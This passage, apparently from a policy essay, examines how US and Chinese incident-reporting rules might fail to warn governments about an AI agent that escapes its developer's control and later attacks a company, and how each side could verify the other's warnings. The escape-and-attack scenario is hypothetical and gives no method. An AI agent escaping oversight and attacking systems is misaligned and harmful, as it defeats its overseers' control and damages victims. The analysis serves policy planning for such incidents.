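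The incident channel may have the most basic problem, because a government can only pass on a warning it has received. In China, the duty to report depends on damage, so the CAC might not hear about an agent that escaped without causing harm and attacked an American company days later. In the United States, a developer's report might go to California's emergency services office, since no general federal duty requires the company to tell the federal government. Even with a working telephone line, Bessent and He could both first learn about the escape from the victim.

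Each side would also have to decide how much to believe the other. Officials in both countries could check a warning about an American model against public accounts from the developer, the victim and outside researchers. If He Lifeng told Bessent that an escaped Chinese agent was under control, Bessent would have far fewer independent ways to check. He might reasonably ask American companies to prepare for an attack anyway.
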